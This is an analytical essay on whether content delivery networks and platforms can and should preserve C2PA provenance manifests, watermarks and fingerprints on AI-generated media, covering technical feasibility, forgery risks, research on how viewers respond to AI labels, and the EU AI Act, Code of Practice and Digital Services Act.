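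If there is no watermark, the software can search by fingerprint alone, which is less reliable. If a method wrongly matches only one pair of unrelated pictures in ten million, searching a repository of a billion entries for a picture that isn't there would still return about 100 wrong matches on average. An attacker can also design a picture whose fingerprint matches that of somebody else's picture. C2PA therefore recommends that a person look at the results of fingerprint searches. In an older version of its guidance, C2PA called for human review of every soft-binding match, including those from watermarks. Human review is feasible for a journalist checking one photograph but not for a platform with millions of uploads a day.

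It is uncertain how often recovery works in practice. In Rijsbosch and colleagues' test, OpenAI's and Google's tools could still detect their companies' watermarks after the uploads, which is encouraging. But a surviving watermark leads back to the full manifest only if the generator stored a copy and the watermark points to it. The test also did not include deliberate removal, to which watermarks are known to be vulnerable.

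C2PA keeps a list of approved watermarking and fingerprinting methods, but being listed doesn't guarantee quality. Under version 2.2 of the specification, an entry must include the method's name and type, a contact address and a web page about the method. It doesn't have to state how much compression the method survives or how often it produces false matches. If a law required platforms to recover lost manifests using "listed" methods, the regulator would need to set its own performance standard.

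A recovered manifest is also weaker evidence than one that arrived with the file. Its hash was computed from the original, so only the watermark or fingerprint links it to the altered copy. But a service that finds the old manifest can include it in a new one. C2PA gives the example of a news company whose older software strips manifests. The company adds a watermark when a photograph arrives, uses it to find the manifest after the old software has finished, and lists the recovered manifest as an ingredient in a new signed one. A platform could do the same to preserve provenance without replacing all its outdated systems at once.

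Lookups also raise privacy questions. C2PA suggests asking the viewer before making a query and computing the fingerprint on the viewer's device, so that the picture itself doesn't go to the repository.

### What the intermediary's signature covers

When a CDN signs a new manifest, it takes responsibility for a limited set of statements. C2PA's specification separates "created" assertions, which come from the signer, from "gathered" assertions, which come from elsewhere, such as text that a user typed. The signer answers for the created assertions but only confirms that the gathered ones are part of the record. OpenAI's manifest keeps OpenAI's signature, so the CDN doesn't become the source of the statement that AI made the picture.

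A signer does not vouch for the accuracy of a photograph's GPS coordinates just because they sit in the file's EXIF fields and the hash covers them, but it does if its software copies them into a "created" metadata assertion. An intermediary worried about liability would want its engineers to handle this distinction correctly, and to leave out or redact personal fields where the rules allow.

The CDN has to vouch that the small picture came from the large one and that resizing was the only change. A viewer can't confirm this from the signatures without the original file. The viewer can compare the picture with a preview if the manifest contains one, but a small preview won't reveal a subtle change. Carrying provenance forward therefore replaces part of a mathematical check with trust in a company. This is still an improvement, because the viewer would have no usable record without the CDN's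 manifest. However, every intermediary with a signing key becomes another possible point of failure.

Services also differ in whose signature they use. Cloudinary signs with its own identity, while AWS MediaConvert has the customer provide the certificate and key, so a broadcaster can sign as itself. A law that imposes a duty on "the intermediary" should probably allow both arrangements, since the broadcaster may be better placed to answer for the video.

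### Forged manifests and stolen keys

The simplest forgery is to edit a genuine manifest, for example by deleting the statement that AI was used. The signature then fails verification, which any competent tool will detect.

A forger can instead write a false manifest and sign it with a certificate they made themselves. The signature will verify, and only the check against the list of trusted authorities will fail. C2PA's *Content Credentials JSON (crJSON) File Format Specification* includes a sample report in which the signature and file hash both pass but the signing certificate is untrusted. An intermediary that checks only the signature and hash would pass the forgery on under its own trusted name, and a viewer who sees that name at the top of the record might not look further down.

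This supports letting services flag bad manifests, as Cloudinary does, and counts against requiring them to pass everything on without comment. The case for letting them delete bad manifests is weaker, because a check can fail harmlessly when an earlier CDN has re-encoded the file, and the damaged record may still help an investigator.

Someone can also strip a genuine manifest and replace it with a different one. C2PA's guidance describes a scenario in which a man takes an old video of civil unrest, replaces the creator's manifest with one he has signed himself, and presents the video as recent. A news producer searches a repository by soft binding, finds the creator's manifest with an earlier timestamp, and rejects the new story. Here the duty to recover lost records would do more good than the duty to preserve them, because an intermediary that only preserved the second manifest would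 be passing on a misleading record.

Stolen keys are the most serious case. Someone who had a CDN's private key could take the authentic camera manifest from any public photograph, attach it to a doctored version, and sign a statement that the CDN had only resized it. Every signature would pass verification, and the forger wouldn't need to break the camera's security.

If a signing key is stolen, the issuer can revoke its certificate, which stops new forgeries from passing as long as checking tools look up the revocation. But under the specification, revocation also invalidates manifests that lack a trusted timestamp, so an enormous number of legitimate images from a busy CDN could fail their checks. Timestamps limit this damage by proving that a signature existed before the theft, and shorter-lived certificates would also help. A mandate that gives many more companies trusted keys should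 include security requirements for those keys.

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* concludes that C2PA isn't yet ready for high-stakes uses such as journalism, financial disclosures and legal evidence. Lawmakers should therefore be careful about how platforms present manifests. But this is a poor reason to discard manifests, since a label on a social media post doesn't need the same level of proof as evidence in court.

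### Which duties are feasible now

The technology is most mature for still images. It gets progressively harder for recorded video, audio and live streams.

| Duty | Images | Recorded video | Audio | Live streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Do not deliberately remove | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Copy ordinary metadata | Yes, after correcting fields such as size and rotation | Yes, where the new format has matching fields | Yes, where the new format has matching fields | Partly |
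| 3. Carry forward with a new signature | Yes, in most common formats | Early; MP4 in beta at Cloudinary | Standard exists, few signs of use by intermediaries | Standard exists, unproven at scale |
| 4. Recover a lost signal | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Not yet practical for most services |
| 5. Show the signal to users | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the player | Yes, beside the stream |

For images, a large platform or CDN could meet the first three duties today, with an exception or a link for thumbnails. It could also show users any provenance information it finds. Recovery depends too much on other people, because a platform can retrieve a manifest only if someone has stored it.

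Recorded video should follow. The hashing methods exist, and broadcasters already sign their own output. According to AWS, Canada's public broadcaster, CBC/Radio-Canada, does so to help viewers confirm that its videos are authentic. But signing a finished video is easier than preserving someone else's record through a conversion, and MediaConvert, a major tool, does only the first. The added file size matters less here because the 40 KB record in the earlier example is tiny next to a video of several megabytes. Software limits may matter more. AWS caps a MediaConvert manifest at 32 KB, so that record wouldn't fit even if the tool were designed to preserve it.

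Audio has had less attention than images. C2PA added support for OGG Vorbis, a common audio format, only in version 2.3, and the image services described above don't cover sound files. A duty to preserve provenance records in audio files would require platforms to build most of the system themselves.

Version 2.3 of the standard also added live video. A stream has no finished file to hash, so the broadcaster's software has to secure it in short segments as it goes out. The hash data for each segment includes a sequence number that increases through the stream. One of the two methods in the specification puts a manifest in every segment. If a platform received a stream in two-second segments and converted it to six quality levels, this method would require it to check 1,800 incoming manifests and sign 10,800 new ones an hour for every channel, each within a second or two. That may well be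 achievable for a few large broadcasts, but for a platform with thousands of amateur streams at once, a visible label and a watermark that survives conversion are more realistic for now.

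## Would preserved signals help people tell what is AI-generated?

Preserving signals would help people recognise some AI-generated media, mostly where nobody has tried to disguise it. How much it helps depends on how many AI tools mark their output and how many platforms turn the marks into labels. People could use the help because synthetic images can be hard to recognise by eye. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment in which participants did little better than chance at telling synthetic faces from real ones, and image generators have improved a great deal since.

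### The chain from AI tool to viewer

Three things have to happen before a provenance signal leads to a label. The AI tool has to mark the file, the mark has to survive until it reaches the service where someone sees the file, and that service has to show it. Multiplying the three shares gives the proportion of AI media that viewers see with a label:

labelled share = share marked × share of marks that survive × share of surviving marks shown

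Suppose AI tools mark 70% of what they make, and platforms show half of the marks that reach them. If 10% of marks survive, viewers see a label on 3.5% of AI media (0.70 × 0.10 × 0.50). If a law raised survival to 90%, that share would rise ninefold to 31.5%, but more than two-thirds of AI media would still have no label. Even if every mark survived, viewers would see a label on only 35%.

| Marked | Survive | Shown | AI media with a label |
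|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10% | 50% | 3.5% |
| 70% | 90% | 50% | 31.5% |
| 70% | 90% | 10% | 6.3% |
| 20% | 90% | 50% | 9% |
| 95% | 90% | 90% | 77% |

The third and fourth rows show how little preservation achieves when another link is weak. These numbers are assumptions, and nobody seems to have good estimates of the real values. Rijsbosch and colleagues found signals in 15 of their 17 test files, but they chose the tools. *What Counts as AI-Generated?*, a March 2026 commentary on the EU's draft labelling code, cites an audit of 50 AI generators in which only eight had invisible watermarks. A few popular tools probably make most AI pictures, so the share of AI pictures with a watermark could be far higher than eight in 50.

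A platform such as Instagram can read a signal before stripping it, so preserving signals does little for its own labels. Preservation helps people who see a picture later, after someone has saved it and posted it elsewhere. Losses compound as a picture passes through more services. If four services handle pictures in turn and each preserves 90% of signals, about 66% survive, but none survive if even one service always strips them.

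### Fakes that arrive without a signal

One objection is that people who want to deceive will remove the signals themselves. Young and colleagues largely agree in the Microsoft study published in February 2026. They note that novices can erase visible marks, cite research in which attackers removed invisible watermarks almost perfectly with little loss of quality, and expect state-level attackers to defeat manifests, watermarks and fingerprints. Suppose only 10% of deliberate fakes still had a mark when their makers uploaded them. If 90% of those marks survived and platforms displayed labels for half of the surviving marks, 4.5% of the deliberate fakes would be labeled.

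But the person who spreads a misleading picture is often not the person who made it. Someone who generates a picture as a joke has no reason to remove its provenance signal, and if the signal is preserved, it could still identify the picture as AI-generated after a stranger reposts it as news. When platforms strip signals by default, careless deceivers also don't have to do it themselves. Young and colleagues expect that recovering lost manifests will help against hobbyists and other unsophisticated adversaries, which seems plausible, although they don't estimate how many fakes come from such people. A separate internal Microsoft analysis of 14 kinds of harm, including harassment, disinformation and phishing, predicted that combining methods could add benefits, but that for some of these harms each method would do little.

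Screenshots and re-filmed copies lose the original metadata, however careful intermediaries are. A watermark can often survive a screenshot, but re-filming is harder to deal with. As Katz explains, a camera that signs its photographs can be pointed at a deepfake on a screen, and it will sign an accurate record of having captured the image. An intermediary that preserved this record would make the fake more convincing. Sony's system records depth information to reveal when the camera was pointed at a flat screen, but this would help viewers only if the checking tool used it.

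Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may not mark their output. Developers can build a watermark into the model, but users can remove it by retraining the model. *EU AI Act Transparency Rules Are Now In Effect* (Santos and Castellanos, 2026) argues that regulators can't enforce marking once a developer has released the weights. Some commercial services also omit provenance signals. Midjourney still embedded no manifest in August 2026, according to Katz.

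A preservation rule can't create missing marks, but it can protect signatures on genuine photographs, which would give viewers a reason to trust some pictures even when many fakes have no marks. Young and colleagues think "certifying reality itself" must be a priority. Certification will take years, because most people take photos with phones, and Apple had not committed to C2PA as of August.

Detectors that look for statistical traces of AI, rather than deliberate marks, can partly make up for missing provenance signals. Young and colleagues speculate that Microsoft's detectors might be about 95% accurate on known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. They also cite research in which off-the-shelf image detectors had precision below 70% on difficult tests. As detectors improve, people will trust them more, so the remaining mistakes will do more damage.

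### What viewers do with a label

Researchers have mostly studied visible AI labels, and the results suggest that people notice them but draw the wrong conclusions. For *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues ran two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post with a misleading AI image, with or without a label. On average, labels reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. A standard deviation measures how widely answers vary, and researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. A plain "AI-generated" label reduced belief by only 0.14 standard deviations in the first experiment, and it did not clearly change people's stated willingness to share the post in either experiment.

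Every image in those experiments was misleading, so a label that only made people more suspicious would have looked like a success. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) designed a better test in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*. They showed 24 news-style posts, which combined AI or human-made images with true or false claims, to 1,354 people in the US and EU. One group saw no labels, another saw a label on every AI image, and a third saw labels that were wrong on a third of the posts.

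Participants correctly rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the image was labeled and 82.1% when it wasn't. But participants who saw labels were less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims illustrated with ordinary photographs. Their overall ability to tell true claims from false ones was slightly lower, at 0.41 compared with 0.47 without labels, on a scale where zero means guessing. Participants apparently treated the label as a judgment of whether the claim was true. The researchers wrote the true captions for the AI images themselves and used equal numbers of each kind of post, so the balance of benefits and harms could differ in a real feed. About three-quarters of the participants who were asked wanted such labels on real platforms.

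A label can therefore tell people that AI made a picture without helping them decide what to believe. Later studies support this. *From AI labels to trust* (October 2026) found that labels made AI videos seem less authentic but didn't directly change trust or willingness to share. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labeling a news article lowered its perceived accuracy in a representative UK sample but had limited broader effects. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policies, which were about as persuasive with an AI label as without one.

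A video may influence even people who accept that it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, ran three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the second, a fictional official appeared to admit taking a bribe, and participants rated his guilt from −3 to +3. The average rating was 2.14 among those who saw the deepfake without a warning, 0.62 among those told beforehand that it was fake, and −0.29 in a control group who saw a version with the confession covered by noise. In the first experiment, 28 of the 52 people who were warned and believed the video was fake still relied on it to conclude that the official was guilty. Because he was fictional, some participants may have treated the video as a clue in a story.

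Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, found the same pattern among 1,250 people in the UK, using a different video in which a fake witness blamed a politician for a hit-and-run. The warning made people less likely to think the politician guilty, but they were still more suspicious than people who never saw the video. These warnings were also much more prominent than typical platform labels, which may well have less effect.

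There is less evidence about detailed provenance displays. Höltervennhoff and colleagues describe an experiment by Feng and colleagues in which participants who saw indicators similar to C2PA's confused the credibility of the media with that of the indicator. When Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked their own focus groups how a platform might identify AI images, few of the 18 participants mentioned embedded metadata. A platform that shows a small "cr" icon shouldn't assume people know what it means.

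Some harms don't depend on whether viewers believe the content is real. Katz suggests that provenance metadata might have reduced the harm from the sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift that drew over 45 million views on X in 2024. But a label wouldn't have made the images less humiliating, and Santos and Castellanos, who work for the human rights group WITNESS, say that disclosure does little for people targeted in this way. Disclosure is more likely to help with a faked investment endorsement, because victims lose money only if they believe it.

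### Unlabelled fakes may look more credible

If people get used to seeing labels on AI images, they may assume that an image without one is real. In 2020, psychologists found a similar effect with fact-checking, where putting warnings on some false headlines made the ones without warnings seem more accurate.

In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested the effect of AI labels on 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. Participants saw 12 posts, half of them with AI images, and judged whether each event had really happened. In two of the three groups, three of the six AI images had labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, an "AI-generated" label lowered an image's perceived authenticity by 0.091 (0.27 standard deviations), while seeing labels on some posts raised the perceived authenticity of unlabelled images by 0.019. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated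 Media Online* also found, in two experiments with 11,044 people, that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

Combining the German figures with the chain gives a rough idea of when labels do more harm than good. If platforms label a share *p* of fakes, the average change in how authentic fakes seem is:

−0.091 × *p* + 0.019 × (1 − *p*)

The two effects cancel out when *p* is about 17%. At 3.5%, fakes on average become slightly more believable (+0.015), and at 31.5%, slightly less (−0.016). This assumes that the effect on unlabelled images doesn't depend on how common labels are. That probably exaggerates the harm at 3.5%, because a quarter of the posts in the experiment had labels. The increase was also clearer for genuine photographs (0.024), where more trust is desirable, than for unlabelled AI images (0.011, statistically indistinguishable from zero).

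The objection is therefore a stronger argument against patchy labelling than against preserving signals, because better preservation would leave fewer fakes unlabelled. Labelling pictures taken with a camera might also help. In the 2020 research, adding "verified" labels to some headlines removed the unwanted effect on unlabelled ones.

### True signals that mislead

A label that reads only "AI" does not distinguish between a photographer who used generative AI to erase a power line and a propagandist who used it to fake a riot. Meta ran into this problem when photographers complained about its "Made with AI" label, which it quickly changed to "AI Info".

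An attacker can exploit the same weakness on purpose. Young and colleagues call this a "reversal" attack, because it makes real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real. In their first scenario:

1. The attacker takes an authentic photograph, perhaps one that embarrasses a politician.
2. They use an AI "fill" or "erase" tool to change an insignificant detail.
3. The tool adds a watermark and a manifest, both of which accurately record that it modified the picture.
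4. A platform reads the watermark and labels the picture as AI-generated or modified. People dismiss the photograph, although everything important in it is real.

This attack involves no forgery, so better cryptography wouldn't help. In a variation, the attacker asks an AI tool for a near-copy of a real photograph, runs the copy through a detector that correctly identifies it as synthetic, and uses the result to discredit the original. Labelling real media as fake can affect people's judgments. When Clark and Lewandowsky falsely told people that a real video of the confession was a deepfake, the average guilt rating was 1.29, compared with 2.18 without a warning.

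Young and colleagues propose showing viewers more detail. If the manifest includes a thumbnail of the original and marks the edited region, a viewer can see, for example, that the AI tool changed only a patch of sky. Viewers can get this information only if intermediaries preserve the manifest, so light editing is a reason to preserve full records instead of reducing them to a yes-or-no flag. Few people will click through to the details, though, and the wording of the label will matter more to everyone else.

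The same study supports carrying manifests forward rather than relying on watermarks. The researchers examined 60 combinations of results from checking a file's manifest, watermark and fingerprint. Only 20 gave high confidence, and in all of those, either the file had a valid manifest that matched it or a watermark led to a stored manifest that matched it exactly. A resized copy with only a watermark meets neither condition. Young and colleagues recommend that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results. If a platform resizes a picture and strips its manifest, a tool that follows this advice may not display the remaining signal. They also suggest that platforms explore adding a manifest when they transform a file, which would solve this problem.

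Microsoft co-founded C2PA, so its preference for manifests is unsurprising. Its report describes their limits, though, and leaves detailed studies of user responses for later work. The report's advice to show only high-confidence results has a drawback, because it lowers the last share in the chain.

### Uses that don't depend on a label

Fact-checkers, researchers, courts and software can read a signal directly, so they don't have to rely on a visible label. If 70% of AI media carried a signal, raising the share of signals that survive from 10% to 90% would let them identify 63% of AI media instead of 7%, provided they have the right tools.

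A fact-checker can spend an hour on one picture, comparing its manifest with earlier versions and calling the photographer, so even weak evidence is useful. Young and colleagues want companies to give forensic investigators access to low-confidence signals that would mislead the public. A manifest may show which tool made a picture and when, which is often enough to disprove a caption, though it can't show that a caption is true.

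Researchers could use preserved signals to measure how much AI-generated media circulates and how far it spreads. Rijsbosch and colleagues' study of real posts showed that researchers often can't currently tell whether an unlabelled fake lost its signal or never had one. Estimates based on preserved signals would still be minimums, because they would miss output from tools that don't add signals.

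Automated systems can check every upload, including the millions of posts whose details nobody will open. A platform could use signals to find networks of accounts that post AI pictures of invented people, or to send a suspicious advertisement to a human reviewer. Young and colleagues also mention fraud prevention within organisations, where an insurer, for example, could check the photographs attached to a claim. Penalising every file with an AI signal would repeat the light-editing mistake at scale, so these systems also need the details of the edit.

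Courts may gain the most from a complete record, but they also need the most certainty. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* warns against relying on C2PA for legal evidence yet. Katz describes a working draft of a US federal evidence rule, Rule 901(c), for disputes about deepfakes. The party alleging a fake would first have to produce enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The other party would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic, which a valid manifest could help them do.

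A missing manifest proves little on its own today. Katz expects this to change as more devices sign their output, because an unexplained absence will begin to count against a party that could have signed a file and didn't. A court could fairly hold the absence against that party only after ruling out that a platform, messaging app or CDN had stripped the manifest.

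## What does European Union law ask of intermediaries?

European Union law requires AI companies to mark what their systems produce, but it doesn't clearly forbid anyone from removing the marks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks platforms to keep the marks but has no rule requiring it. A separate law requires the largest platforms to deal with the risks of deepfakes. That law might support a duty to read provenance signals, but it only weakly supports a duty to pass them on.

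### The two duties in Article 50

Article 50(2) of the AI Act applies to providers, meaning those who develop an AI system, or have one developed, and put it on the EU market under their own name. Providers of generative systems must put a mark on the outputs that software can read, so that it is possible to detect that AI made or altered them. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, given cost and the state of the art.

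Article 50(4) requires deployers, who use an AI system under their own authority for professional purposes, to label deepfakes. They must also label AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless it has gone through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that a deepfake closely resembles a person, object, place or event that exists or plausibly could, and falsely appears authentic. The AI picture of a collapsed bridge would count if it looked like a news photograph, even if the bridge never existed. The provider's hidden mark doesn't satisfy the deployer's duty to label deepfakes, because people must be able to notice the label without a special tool.

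Both duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, extended the deadline for the marking duty to 2 December 2026 for generative systems already on the market. Rijsbosch and colleagues ran their upload tests in September, when EU law did not yet require generators launched before August to mark their output.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm William Fry. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. The Commission's AI Office handles some cases, including those involving AI systems built into very large platforms.

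None of these fines applies to a service that only strips a mark from someone else's picture. Article 50 requires providers to add marks and deployers to add labels, but it contains no general ban on removing either. The closest provision is the requirement that marks be robust. In effect, the AI Act makes providers responsible for marks that can withstand what intermediaries do to files, rather than requiring intermediaries to handle marks carefully. This works reasonably well for watermarks but can't work for metadata, because no provider can design a metadata field that survives software that doesn't copy it.

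### Why a host is neither provider nor deployer

A platform that stores and displays a user's picture didn't develop the AI system that made it, so it isn't the provider. According to the law firm Covington, the Commission reasoned in its May 2026 draft guidelines that platforms that only pass on other people's AI content aren't deployers either, because they don't exercise "authority" over the AI system. The Commission still encouraged them to preserve marks and labels.

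The European Commission's final *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) keep hosts outside the provider and deployer roles but say they are "strongly encouraged to preserve the marking and labelling" (paragraphs 16 and 17). The added "strongly" suggests that the Commission regards stripping as a real problem. It has no legal effect, because the guidelines aren't binding and encouragement creates no obligation.

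The guidelines also arrived late. The European Commission approved the English text on 20 July, but its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) notes that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, once translations were ready. The Commission formally adopted them on 5 November, and they appear in the Official Journal as C/2026/6005. For the first three months that Article 50 applied, companies had to work from a text that the Commission had published but not yet formally adopted.

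The roles depend on what a company does with a particular file, so one company can have several. This is how they would apply to the bridge picture:

| Who handles the picture | Role under the AI Act | What the law requires | What the Commission encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, whose system makes it | Provider | Mark it and make the mark detectable | Add details such as the system's name and the time |
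| An advertising agency that makes and publishes it | Deployer | Label it as a deepfake | Use the EU's icon |
| A private person who makes and posts it for fun | Neither | Nothing under Article 50 | Keep existing marks and labels |
| Instagram, displaying the post | Neither | Nothing under Article 50 | Preserve marks and labels |
| Meta's AI tool, if someone uses it to change the picture substantially | Meta is the provider | Mark the new output | Record what the tool changed |
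| A CDN that resizes it | Neither | Nothing under Article 50 | Preserve marks and labels |

Ordinary file processing is unlikely to turn a host into a provider with marking duties. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026), the guidelines treat format conversion and minor cropping as standard editing, which the marking duty doesn't cover. A CDN that used AI to compress pictures would therefore probably not have to mark them.

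The treatment of private individuals, in the third row, leaves a larger gap. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, read the May draft as saying that individuals who publicly spread deepfakes on matters of public interest might have to disclose them. The Commission's later answers suggest otherwise. They describe making deepfakes and sharing them on social media in a personal capacity as outside the AI Act, unless the person regularly earns money from it or otherwise acts professionally. Santos and Castellanos of WITNESS consider this the most consequential exemption, because it removes the labelling duty from viral, privately made deepfakes and shifts the burden to platforms. However, Article 50 does not require platforms to take on that burden. The only signal it guarantees for these deepfakes is the provider's mark, which a host may lawfully discard.

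### What the Code of Practice requires

Companies can show that they comply with Article 50(2) and (4) by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026. Six independent experts led the drafting, which involved more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of national representatives, have since judged the Code adequate. Companies that don't sign have to show that they comply in other ways and can expect more questions from regulators.

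The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) uses "will" for measures that signatories must follow and that authorities will monitor, and "encouraged" for measures that are recommended but voluntary. Measure 1.2, on the removal of marks, uses both words.

Signatories "will" make best efforts to preserve metadata, in these ways:

- **Input to their own AI systems.** When someone feeds a marked file into a signatory's AI system and the system turns it into a new output, the signatory keeps the existing metadata marks and doesn't intentionally alter or remove them. This applies as far as it is technically feasible and open standards make the marks recognisable. The signatory may change or replace metadata in good faith where that is necessary to keep it accurate, or for purposes such as security audits and research.
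- **Terms of use.** The signatory forbids deployers and other third parties from intentionally removing or tampering with metadata marks, with the same exceptions. For open-source systems, it is enough to alert users to this good practice in the documentation.
- **Removal tools.** Signatories don't sell, offer or advertise tools whose purpose is to get around the marks.

Signatories that run a platform or search engine, or otherwise distribute content to the public, are only "encouraged" to make sure their services preserve metadata marks on AI content.

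Oddly, the Code treats a company such as Meta differently depending on which of its products handles a picture. If a user gives OpenAI's bridge picture to Meta's AI tool and asks it to add snow, Meta has committed to try its best to keep OpenAI's metadata. But Meta may discard the metadata without breaking any commitment under the Code if the user uploads the same picture to Instagram. Meta must also forbid users of its AI tools from intentionally removing marks, even though its own upload software can remove them from every picture it processes.

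The ban in the terms of use does little to close the gap. OpenAI can enforce its terms against its customers, but Instagram doesn't accept those terms when a customer uploads something to it. Under the Code, signatories aren't responsible for whether third parties obey the ban.

The request to platforms is also narrow. It covers metadata but not watermarks, which the Code leaves to providers to make robust. It applies only to marks on AI content, so a platform could comply and still strip a camera's signature from a genuine photograph. It also doesn't explain what "preserve" means when a file is resized. The exception for keeping metadata accurate would sensibly let an AI provider replace an outdated manifest with a new signed one, but the sentence on platforms has no similar detail. A platform could therefore copy a manifest into a thumbnail it no longer matched and say that it had followed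 the advice.

Visible labels raise a similar problem. According to Paul, Weiss, Section 2 of the Code, which covers deployers, calls for labels to be embedded in the content where possible. A label in the pixels survives recompression. But Garina notes that deployers may also use labelling tools provided by large platforms. If such a tool draws the label in the app rather than in the picture, anyone who saves the picture gets a copy without the label.

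### How the removal rule changed during drafting

The removal measure seems to have narrowed between the first draft and the final text. The European Commission published its *First draft of the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* in December 2025. The legal news site Mondaq has a summary of an early draft, apparently this one, which describes measures providers were expected to take to preserve "detectable marks". That phrase would naturally include watermarks, but the final measure covers only metadata and is limited to best efforts.

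The drafters were still revising this part in March 2026. In the second draft, which the European Commission (2026) published that month, they asked for technical comments on the revised measures under Commitment 1, which contains the removal rule in the final Code.

Another change had a clearer legal reason. The first draft would have imposed firm obligations on companies that supply AI models for others to build into systems, but the final Code invites them to take part voluntarily. Slaughter and May (2026), a law firm, points out that this fits Article 50, which imposes duties only at the level of AI systems. The same reasoning applies to platforms. The European Commission explains in a page of answers, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, that the Code imposes no obligations beyond the AI Act. Since the Act doesn't require hosts to preserve marks, the drafters couldn't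 properly have written "will" in the sentence about platforms.

### Which platforms signed

The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories in its 18 November update. Of these, 103 had signed Section 1, for providers, and 219 had signed Section 2, for deployers, so 56 had signed both.

| Company | Services that handle other people's media | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp | Signed | Not signed |
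| Google | YouTube, Google Search | Signed | Not signed |
| Microsoft | LinkedIn, Bing | Signed | Not signed |
| TikTok | TikTok | Not signed | Not signed |
| X | X | Not signed | Not signed |
| Snap | Snapchat | Not signed | Not signed |
| Pinterest | Pinterest | Not signed | Not signed |

The European Commission's signing instructions let companies choose which sections to sign, but not which commitments to accept within a section. Meta, Google and Microsoft therefore accepted the whole removal measure for their AI tools, though the part that covers their platforms is only an encouragement. The sentence on platforms applies only to signatories, so it doesn't cover TikTok, X, Snap or Pinterest, but the guidelines' broader request does.

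Not signing proves little about how a platform treats files. TikTok hasn't signed, yet it adds its own AI signal to downloaded copies.

The companies that did sign mostly discuss their AI products in their statements. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, links the decision to Google's work on C2PA and its SynthID watermark. Reinisch (2026), Meta's vice-president for public policy in Europe, supports "durable, technically-feasible and sustainable" identification methods in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, but doesn't promise to keep metadata on Facebook or Instagram.

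### Could the Digital Services Act require preservation?

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online intermediaries. It places its heaviest duties on "very large" platforms and search engines, which the Commission designates once they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess the systemic risks that arise from how they work and are used, including risks to elections and public debate. Article 35 requires them to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks, and the Commission can fine a service up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for failing to do so.

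Article 35(1)(k) lists one possible measure against deepfakes, which is for platforms to make them "distinguishable through prominent markings when presented on their online interfaces" and give users an easy way to flag such content. The list of measures begins with "may include, where applicable", so a platform can choose another measure that deals with the risk effectively.

An argument for deriving a preservation duty from Article 35 would go like this:

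1. A very large platform finds that realistic AI fakes on its service threaten, for example, an election.
2. It must take reasonable and effective measures, and the law names prominent labels as one of them.
3. Provenance signals are an inexpensive way to recognise some of the fakes, so ignoring them would be unreasonable.
4. People save pictures and post them again. If the platform strips the signals from the copies it serves, it damages its own ability to recognise the pictures when they return.
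5. The platform should therefore keep the signals in those copies.

The first three steps are fairly strong. A regulator could reasonably ask why a platform discards a manifest without reading it, especially since recital 136 of the AI Act describes marks and labels as particularly relevant to the DSA's rules on systemic risk. The fourth is weaker, because a platform that labels the picture on arrival and keeps a fingerprint to recognise later copies could comply with Article 35(1)(k) while serving files without their manifests. That provision concerns what the platform presents on its own interface, so it offers little help to someone who later sees the picture in a messaging app or on a competitor's site.

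Preservation could still become part of DSA enforcement. The Commission can publish guidelines that recommend measures against specific risks, and can accept binding commitments from a platform under investigation. A platform might well offer to preserve Content Credentials to settle a case about deepfakes. Such a commitment would bind only that company, and only after an investigation. It would not cover CDNs or smaller platforms.

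The DSA also makes it harder for a national government to act sooner on its own. It is meant to harmonise the rules for intermediaries, and under its recitals, member states should not add national requirements on the matters it covers. A French or Spanish law requiring platforms to preserve provenance would probably face a challenge on that ground, so a general duty would most likely have to come from the EU.

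### The ban on general monitoring

Article 8 of the DSA prohibits authorities from imposing a general obligation on intermediaries to monitor what they transmit or store, or to look actively for signs of illegal activity. A platform might argue that a preservation duty would violate this. The answer depends on which of the five duties the law imposes:

| Duty | Does EU law require it of hosts now? | Is Article 8 likely to be a problem? |
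|---|---|---|
| 1. Do not deliberately remove | No | No, because the host only has to leave something alone |
| 2. Copy to processed versions | No | No, because software can copy fields without judging the content |
| 3. Carry forward with a new signature | No | Probably not, since the software checks a record that came with the file |
| 4. Recover a lost signal | No | Possibly, if the host has to search every upload |
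| 5. Show the signal to users | Very large platforms may have to, if labels are the right response to a risk | Not for signals already in the file; probably yes for a duty to find every deepfake |

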